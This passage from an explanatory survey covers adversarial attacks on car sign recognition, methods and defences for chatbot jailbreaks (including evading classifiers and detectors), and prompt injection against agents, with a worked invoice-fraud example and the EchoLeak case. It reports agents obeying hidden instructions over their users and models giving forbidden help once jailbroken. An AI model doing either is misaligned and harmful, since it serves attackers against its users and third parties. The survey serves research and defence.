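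Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability p. Then:

- a hiding attack succeeds with probability pᵐ
- an appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and five stretches, the hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and the appearing attack 97%. The same reasoning, applied to published hiding attacks, gave an estimated system-level success rate of 6.6% for one that had fooled its target model in 56.8% of frames.

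The formula treats the stretches as independent, but a pattern that works at 25 metres is probably more likely to work at 20 metres, so the formula may exaggerate how hard it is to hide the sign. The slow test speed also favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph, so it has many more chances to register the sign at the slower speed.

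Memory also can't account for the whole gap. C1 showed no such memory and still resisted every attack, while the one function the attacks fooled has it. The commercial models may differ too much from the academic detectors, but nobody outside the companies can inspect them.

### From a misread sign to the brakes

A wrong icon on the dashboard may not affect how the car moves. In an automated vehicle, the detector passes its detections to a tracker, which combines them over successive frames. A planner then selects the car's action, and a controller operates the brakes.

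Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how far detection errors carry through this chain. They printed full-size STOP signs with published attacks meant to hide the sign from detectors, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then fed detections at the same rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and standard controllers. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against the detector, but at 25 to 35 mph the simulated car never ran a STOP sign under any of the attacks.

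The tracker compensated for the detector's errors because, with Apollo's settings, it starts following an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. If an attack has a 60% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance that it hides the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If the chance per frame is 98%, the chance for all six is 89%. The misses also have to occur before the car reaches its braking distance, which was about 15 metres at 30 mph. Under one attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker kept it.

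The researchers then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances at which the car still has to decide whether to stop. The share of simulated runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose from zero to about 70% on average. The results varied widely. One attack always worked at 35 mph but succeeded in only 10% of runs at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment. The system had seemed robust partly because the earlier attacks were strong at the wrong distances. Tracking also protected pedestrians much less. When simulated pedestrians wore T-shirts with an older adversarial pattern, the car hit them in about 47% of runs even without the redesign.

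Other sensors can correct only some errors. Lidar and radar measure shape and distance, so they cannot distinguish a 30 from an 80 on a sign, but the system can check its reading against a map that records the speed limit. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that it uses anything but the camera. A second sensor helps more with vehicles and pedestrians, because an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data may still appear in the camera image.

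It is uncertain how much combining sensors helps against attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors. Attacks on such systems can also succeed. One group made an object that neither the camera nor the lidar detected, and another placed false lidar points so that the lidar data outweighed the camera data.

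Later stages can also make an error worse. A false vehicle directly in front of the car would cause hard braking but is difficult to create with lidar spoofing. A false moving vehicle further away is easier to create, and it can still make the car brake if the tracker gives it a path and the prediction software extends that path in front of the car. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this feasible with existing equipment if the attacker can keep the false vehicle visible over many frames. They base this on tracing how errors spread through a typical system, which is weaker evidence than a road test.

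### Disagreement over the risk

Wang, Xie and colleagues conclude that existing hiding attacks, which stop a system from detecting a real sign, are unlikely to affect commercial sign recognition in general. Ma and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on that study, then reported a 97% success rate on two production cars. The results are compatible because the second study used appearing attacks, which make a car detect a sign that isn't there, and these are easier when the car remembers signs it has detected. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to design 60-centimetre posters that resembled street art or logos, and drove each car past the poster ten times per set-up. Successful attacks made the car display either a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign.

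The evidence that such a poster would make a real car brake is weaker. Ma and colleagues judged success on the production cars by what the display showed, and tested braking only in a simulator. There, a false STOP sign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while the earlier attacks used for comparison caused none. The posters were also more conspicuous than the idea suggests. Of 121 survey participants, 21% thought they saw a real sign, but only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life.

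If a car only displays the signs it detects, the driver can look at the poster and ignore it. Cars that change speed automatically lack that check, and they need a defence that works throughout the approach, because a single false detection may be enough for the attack to succeed. A defence against hiding attacks may need to work only once. Hiding attacks are also less attractive to a vandal, who could steal the STOP sign instead and mislead human drivers too.

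The successful attacks on production cars were all carried out by researchers in tests, which show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries. Real attackers may prefer simple methods when those work, as the cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier suggest.

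## Jailbreaks: users who get a chatbot to break its developer's rules

Jailbreaking a chatbot takes less equipment than attacking a car, because the user needs only an account and something to type. The victim is usually someone outside the conversation. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, cite cases in which lone attackers used models to plan shootings and bombings, and states used them for cyberattacks.

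*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P that the model refuses, by submitting a modified prompt P′. As in a chat window, the user can read the replies and try again, but cannot see the parameters, change the system prompt or edit earlier turns. Customers who use a model through a programming interface can often write the system prompt and supply invented earlier turns, so Timm and colleagues include attacks that use both.

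An attack on an image classifier makes limited changes to an image so that the model gives it the wrong label. A jailbreak has no correct label to move away from, and the attacker can write anything, from a page of fiction to gibberish. A jailbroken model competently does something it could already do, rather than making a mistake such as misreading a stop sign.

Tests of jailbreaks also differ in what counts as success. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply and did not grade its accuracy. Most later tests have stricter criteria, so their success rates are hard to compare with those from early tests.

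### Two accounts of why refusals fail

Safety training makes a model likely to begin a refusal after certain kinds of prompt. The model has also learned to continue internet text and to follow instructions.

Wei and colleagues proposed that these kinds of training can conflict, which they called competing objectives. In one of their attacks, the user asks the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. Developers train the model to follow instructions and penalise it for refusing harmless ones, so it tends to write the phrase. A refusal is then unlikely, because refusals very rarely follow enthusiastic agreement in internet text. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another attack forbids the model from using the usual wording of refusals. When the researchers reversed those rules, the attack failed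 on every prompt in the test set.

Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than the rest of training. GPT-4's training data included enough Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, for the model to follow instructions written in it. Its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form, so the model could follow such requests but had not learned to refuse them.

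To test both ideas, Wei and colleagues used them to design new attacks, which they tried on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the two developers' safety tests and 317 more that both models refused when asked directly. The attacks succeeded on all 32 prompts from the safety tests and on over 96% of prompts overall. Predicting new attacks is better evidence for the ideas than explaining old ones, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood.

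The two accounts also imply that making models bigger won't solve the problem. A larger model still has conflicting objectives, and it can process more ciphers and languages that its safety training may have missed. This prediction has held up fairly well. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance in a public attack competition. These scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

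### Families of attack

Timm and colleagues, who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums. Many reframe the request, for example by giving the model a role to play, a document with gaps to fill in or a claim of authority. Others disguise it with a cipher, a translation or a picture of the text. Rare languages help attackers for the same reason Base64 does.

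A user can fill a long context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with similar requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern. The user can also bury the request among many unrelated tasks. Multi-turn attacks start with a harmless request and work towards the real one. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) explains their success with both of Wei's accounts: the model has learned to follow instructions from turn to turn, and developers did most of their safety training and testing on shorter, single-topic exchanges.

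Attackers usually combine techniques, and the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million valid variants. If the mismatched generalisation explanation is right, techniques that a model withstands separately may succeed together, because the combined prompt is less like anything in the safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes this as its hypothesis.

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four leading models, trying 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-chosen ones on each. Their requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

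| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the experts' combinations, which the experts had not tuned to any particular model. The experts mostly exploited the same weak spots as the random search but used fewer and better techniques. The zeros for the other two models are evidence of resistance only to widely known attacks, because the test excluded methods that adjust a prompt in response to the model's replies.

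### Gradient search for a suffix

One family of automated attacks descends directly from adversarial examples. The attacker appends a string of tokens S, the suffix, to a harmful request x and searches for the suffix that makes a chosen opening y\*, some phrase of agreement, as likely as possible. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, write the goal as:

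minimise −log p(y\* | x, S) over all suffixes S

This attack has the same form as the targeted attack on an image classifier, with y\* in place of the wrong label. It also exploits competing objectives, because a reply that opens with agreement usually goes on to answer.

The gradient helps an attacker less with text than with images. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient estimates how the loss would change if those numbers moved a little. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only swap one token for another. The swap moves the numbers a long way, often to a place where the gradient's estimate is wrong.

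Zou and colleagues' 2023 method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps in a suffix added to the prompt. If the suffix has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000, there are about a million possible single-token swaps. The attack ranks them by gradient, runs the model on a few hundred promising ones, keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss and repeats the process. The attack needs the model's parameters and a lot of computation, but an attacker can prepare a suffix on an openly released model and hope that it also works on the target.

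Suffixes found this way tend to be gibberish, which a filter can catch because the text is so improbable. However, the attacker can search for suffixes that also evade the filter. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for detection to the loss and attacked HiddenDetect, a published detector that looks for internal activity typical of refusals, which they had set to flag 5% of harmless prompts. On the model Llama 2, 78% of the attacks both jailbroke the model and escaped detection, and on Vicuna 90% did. Both are small, old models, and the attacker had full access to the model and detector, so this is a worst case. The researchers' own detector still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on Vicuna, but they had designed those attacks themselves.

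### Training models to refuse more reliably

Developers can train a language model on attacks, as they do with image classifiers. OpenAI uses an attacker model, GPT-Red, to write jailbreaks and trains its chatbots to resist them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often two generations of models refused a fixed set of such jailbreaks with the safeguards around the model switched off.

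| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to score low. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

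A refusal rate of 97.3% also offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each new prompt had an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 prompts. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who learns from each refusal may do better. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns, in which a model passes only if it withstands every attempt. It reports that Astra did better on this test than its predecessors.

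Stricter training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, which is enough for a biologist to notice.

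### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also have separate models check the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system with two such models. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content, so the company can generate new training data when the rules change. The first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23% more computation.

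*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design. Attackers split a harmful request into pieces, scattered them through harmless material and had the chatbot reassemble them, which got the request past the input classifier. They also had the chatbot answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that checked the answer without the question. Such attacks also reduce the quality of the chatbot's answers. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two of these attacks.

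The successor reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. Most traffic never reaches the expensive classifier. A linear probe first computes a score from a, the list of numbers that the chatbot produces internally while writing:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The chatbot computes a anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with open models, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The system sends conversations with high probe scores, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier, then uses a weighted average of the probe and classifier scores to decide.

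Anthropic paid outsiders to attack this system and three others. The participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model would give.

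| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe (final system) | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

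The final system clearly needs much less computation than the older design. If the older design still added about 23% to the computation needed to run the chatbot, the final system would add less than 1%. Its refusal rate is also far below the first version's 0.38%, but the older design, as rebuilt for this comparison, had already achieved most of that reduction, and both intermediate systems refused less.

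There is less evidence that the final system is harder to break. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with about 3.7 expected at the older design's rate. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, found the vulnerability after 30 hours and never got adequate answers to all eight questions. They also never got adequate answers to all eight from the two-stage system without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system using automated tools and considerable effort.

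### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, its experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak one system using an attack that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a newly invented attack.

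In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took about five hours. The institute usually finds jailbreaks for other harmful requests much more easily, partly because developers build some monitors to cover only one subject. The talk attributes the gains in resistance to targeted investment by companies, which is consistent with the weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

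The UK AI Security Institute continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. In February it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed model until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

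The only account here of the institute's tests on GPT-5.6 is second-hand. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that OpenAI's July system card reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. Timm and colleagues found none in the same model generation. The results are compatible because the institute's experts could adapt their attacks and had extensive inside information about the safeguards, while the leaderboard tested fixed combinations.

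OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra and found no jailbreak that both unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model's abilities sufficiently intact. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyber exploits, and the company added mitigations. It concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and costly to find.

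Safeguards that experts can break in six or seven hours would hardly stop a state. But unlike the testers, outsiders can't see which safeguard blocked an attempt, and they risk losing their accounts. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts.

### When the user has the parameters

These defences all assume that the developer runs the model. Once a developer has released the parameters, the user no longer needs a clever prompt and can retrain the model. An adversarial suffix changes the input and leaves the parameters θ alone. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, does the reverse:

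minimise over θ the average of −log p(y | x), for pairs of a harmful request x and a compliant answer y

Developers use much the same procedure to teach refusal in the first place. The difficulty of using gradients on text also disappears, because parameters are numbers that can change by small amounts.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from open-weight models. Users can also leave out any classifiers that came with the model, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service have a milder form of this problem because they can still monitor the resulting model.

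Developers could instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that users can extract less of it from the model. The institute saw early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but considers it unclear how precisely developers can target the filtering. It also estimated that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones. Strong safeguards on the best closed models may therefore mainly delay access to the same abilities without safeguards.

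### Refusals when the model has tools

Safety training may also protect less when a developer turns a chatbot into an agent. The direct test is to give a model the same harmful requests in a plain chat and with tools, and compare how often it complies. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, cites three 2025 studies to support the view that building an agent around a model makes it significantly more vulnerable. It also reports that many agents built for offensive security work carry out tasks that the underlying model often refuses when asked directly.

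The direction of this effect is better established than its size. The survey's summary gives no common rate, and the gap presumably depends on the model, the tools and how each study counts compliance. A chatbot complies by writing an answer, but an agent may start a task and fail, and researchers have to decide whether to count that as compliance.

Mismatched generalisation is a plausible explanation. A model that learned to refuse in conversations has to recognise harm in a file listing or a half-finished series of tool calls, where each step may look like routine work. Since launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated agent tasks to its cyber safety training to teach its models to act safely as well as answer safely, which is consistent with this explanation.

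## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what the model reads

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user has done nothing wrong and often sees no sign of the attack. This differs from a jailbreak, which requires a user who wants the forbidden answer.

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes a private report that the company sent to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after finding the flaw in text-classification tasks. Preamble published it that September, ten days after Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) popularised the attack's name, which a Twitter user had used in May. Willison described a translation service that joins a developer's fixed instruction to a customer's text. If that text contains an order, GPT-3 may obey the order instead of translating it. Three days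 after Willison's post, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that answered every mention of remote work, and a stranger's tweet got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

In both cases the attacker sent text straight to the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker can also put the text somewhere the application will later read it. They wrote instructions on a web page in a form invisible to people. When a user had the page open in Microsoft's Edge browser with the Bing Chat sidebar enabled, the chatbot read the instructions and they affected its behaviour. The attacker needs little skill, no optimisation and almost no knowledge of the model. Stating a goal may even be enough, with the model left to work out details such as which searches would turn up support for a false claim.

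### One sequence with several authors

A language model computes

p(next token | developer's instructions, user's request, retrieved text)

The model receives its instructions and the text it reads as a single sequence of tokens. Which parts it acts on depends on their wording, their position and the model's training. Developers put markers between the parts, but these are also tokens, and the model has only learned what usually follows them.

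Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a flaw that arises when a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username. A visitor can delete a table by typing characters that end the username, followed by a command to delete the table. Parameterised queries prevent this: the site sends the command with a placeholder in it, and sends the username separately. The database works out the structure of the command from the first part alone, then fills in the username as a value, so nothing the visitor types can change the structure.

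In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. One of OpenAI's models already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but text in the input could still override the instruction. By April 2023 he thought that reliable separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A database handles commands and values differently, which gives a defence a distinction to enforce, whereas a language model uses all of its text in the same way, to predict the next token.

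Users also often want the model to act on what it reads. Someone who asks an assistant to set up a program according to its manual wants it to follow instructions that a stranger wrote. Requiring the model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would stop the attack, but it would also make the assistant useless for this task.

### An invoice with a second account number

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay this month's invoice from a paper supplier. An attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a line to the attachment. When the assistant is ready to pay, its context contains the following, in this order:

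| Part of the context | Who wrote it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Help the accounts department and be brief |
| Tool descriptions | Developer and tool suppliers | How to search email, open an attachment and make a payment |
| Request | User | Pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier |
| Two tool calls, with the email found | Model and supplier | A search for the email, the email itself, a request to open the attachment |
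| Attachment | Supplier and attacker | €4,200 to the account ending in 310, then a note in white letters on white that the supplier has changed banks and that assistants should pay the account ending in 884 |

The model now writes a payment call with three arguments. The payee and the amount are correct. The context contains two possible account numbers, and the model was trained on many documents in which a later correction replaces an earlier figure. The number ending in 884 may therefore be the more probable continuation, and the model writes it.

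The harness checks that the call has the right format and executes it, and the bank accepts it because the assistant uses the user's access. The harness then adds a confirmation to the context, and the model reports that it has paid the invoice. If the user opens the attachment to check, they see only the account ending in 310. They may learn of the theft when the supplier sends a reminder.

The attacker could also have replaced the printed account number without adding a note. This is ordinary invoice fraud, with no instruction for a defence to find. Parameterised queries have the same limit, since they can't stop a visitor from typing a false address. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have to compare the account number with the supplier's earlier invoices.

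### Where the text gets in

An attacker can plant instructions in web pages, shared documents and public code repositories, then wait for a model to retrieve them. Greshake and colleagues note that the attacker can also raise a planted page's ranking in search results. Email lets the attacker choose the victim, because an assistant that sorts incoming mail reads messages from anyone. Users can also introduce the instructions themselves, for example by pasting a passage from a website that adds instructions to whatever its visitors copy. The planted text can be short, because it can direct the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere. Images, an agent's stored memory and messages from other agents can also carry instructions.

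Agents add two more entry points, tool results and tool descriptions. Tool results often include text written by outsiders, such as a calendar entry or a database field. A tool's supplier writes its description, and the model reads it before choosing a tool, so a hostile description can influence tasks that never use that tool.

Researchers have tested tool results far more than tool descriptions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this matters by giving each of 13 models an attacker-controlled tool and adding the same hostile text either to the tool's results or to its description. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024 that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, and pairs ordinary user tasks with an attacker's goals. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

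On average the two placements differed little, with 37.5% of attacks succeeding through results and 31.5% through descriptions. The gap was much larger for some models. For Gemini 3 Flash the rate was 8.8% through results and 74.6% through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 it was 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of 78 pairs of models (45%), which model was safer depended on the placement. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen in about half of the pairs.

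A buyer who compared models only on their resistance to hostile tool results would therefore learn almost nothing about which one best resists hostile descriptions. However, testing only tool results would not badly mislead a buyer about most individual models. The median model's worse rate was only 1.4 percentage points above its rate for tool results. The average gap was 9.1 points, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. The study used one main style of hostile text, so other wording could change which placement is worse for a given model.

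### Defences that rely on the model

The simplest defence is to put delimiters around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. An attacker may forge the closing delimiter, and even intact delimiters work only if the model follows that instruction. A stronger form of this defence, called spotlighting, marks or transforms the text so that the model can recognise it throughout. A related defence is to repeat the user's request after the tool results, so that the model reads it last.

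Other defences change the model. The developer can train it to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. This works best when instructions openly conflict, but the note in the invoice doesn't contradict the request to pay the supplier and even appears to help with it.

Training on separated channels comes closest to a parameterised query. The developer reserves special tokens to mark where trusted instructions end and data begins, and the harness deletes these tokens from outside text so that nobody can forge the boundary. The developer then trains the model on examples with a hostile instruction i inside the retrieved text r:

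minimise over θ the average of −log p(y | u, r + i)

Here u is the user's request and y is a reply that serves the user and ignores i. Ordinary software enforces the boundary, but the model only learns to ignore instructions from beyond it. This is adversarial training again, and how well it works depends on the attacks the developer trains on.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection, thousands of times*, reports an experiment on training models to resist prompt injection. Researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small open model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with three methods that were not used in the training. In the worst case for each copy, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the one trained on the larger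 collection and on 11 against the other. The same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They attribute it partly to repetition, because a tool that has found one working trick keeps rewording it. The test was small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the result is a good reason to distrust a vendor that advertises how many attacks it trained on.

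A detector is a separate model that reads each piece of outside text and blocks it if it seems to contain an injection, without changing the main model. Attackers can write injections that target the detector as well as the main model, and Willison's 2022 post includes an example in which this worked. Lists of forbidden phrases are even less effective because, as David C notes, attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

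Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several of these defences on AgentDojo, using the older model GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
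| Detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Offering only the tools the task seems to need | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Second model that removes suspicious text | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. When a detector discards a whole document, such as an invoice, the agent can't complete tasks that depend on it. Removing only the suspicious passage disrupts far fewer tasks, because the rest of the document still reaches the agent.

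Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who built the defence in the last row, take its zero mainly as a sign that the benchmark is too easy. They found weak attacks, software bugs and flawed success measures in several popular benchmarks. On a different benchmark, Agent Security Bench, 16.3% of attacks got past the same defence, which the researchers attribute largely to the benchmark counting harmless actions as successful attacks.

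How well these defences work also depends on where the injected text enters. Sakib and colleagues tested three of them on three models in the banking tasks. Repeating the user's request reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks through tool descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%. Spotlighting made almost no difference to either kind of attack. Filtering the tools stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

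### How often attacks work now

Newer models resist the standard attacks much better. In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the instructions in 20% to 92% of hostile tool results, depending on the setting, while GPT-5.4 followed them in none of about 400. But when the same text was in a tool description, GPT-5.4 followed it 29.4% of the time on average, so its resistance depended on where the instructions appeared.

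Training can also help small models resist prompt injection. PIPETTE, a system described in Zorz's report, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

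Public competitions are a harder test because people invent new attacks for them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and the participants tried to manipulate them without the user noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

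*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier competition that compared attacks through third-party material with attacks typed directly to the agent. Attempts to make agents reveal confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time through third-party material and 7.8% of the time directly. For prohibited content, the figures were 15.9% and 4.8%. The gap may exist because developers had focused their safety training more on what users type. The two competitions used different tasks and models, so the lower rates in 2026 are only weak evidence of progress.

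A success rate per attempt can also understate the risk, because it counts failed drafts. A participant who fails 199 times and succeeds once has a success rate of 0.5%, but has still found a text that works. Outside a competition, that person can put the text on a web page, where every visiting agent could read it.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known flaw in a deployed product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot and published in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. The attacker hid instructions in an ordinary-looking email, which the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email and added it to the model's context along with internal documents. The instructions made the model put confidential details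 into the address of an image, and the victim's software sent those details to the attacker when it automatically loaded the image.

Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if it were meant for its human recipient. A second safeguard removed outside links from replies but missed a less common way of writing them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Greshake and colleagues had warned two years earlier that email assistants could leak data this way.

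EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so it doesn't show how often criminals attempt such attacks. In April 2026, two companies published evidence from the open web. Google searched for phrases typical of known injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection, so Google's researchers had the language model Gemini judge whether each phrase was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand.

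Much of what remained did little or no harm. Website owners tried to change an assistant's tone, add context to its summaries or promote their own business. One tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the visitor's files. Most looked like experiments or pranks, and few used the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

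The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive leaves out most social media, all pages behind a login, and email, the route that EchoLeak used. A search for known phrases will also miss new ones.

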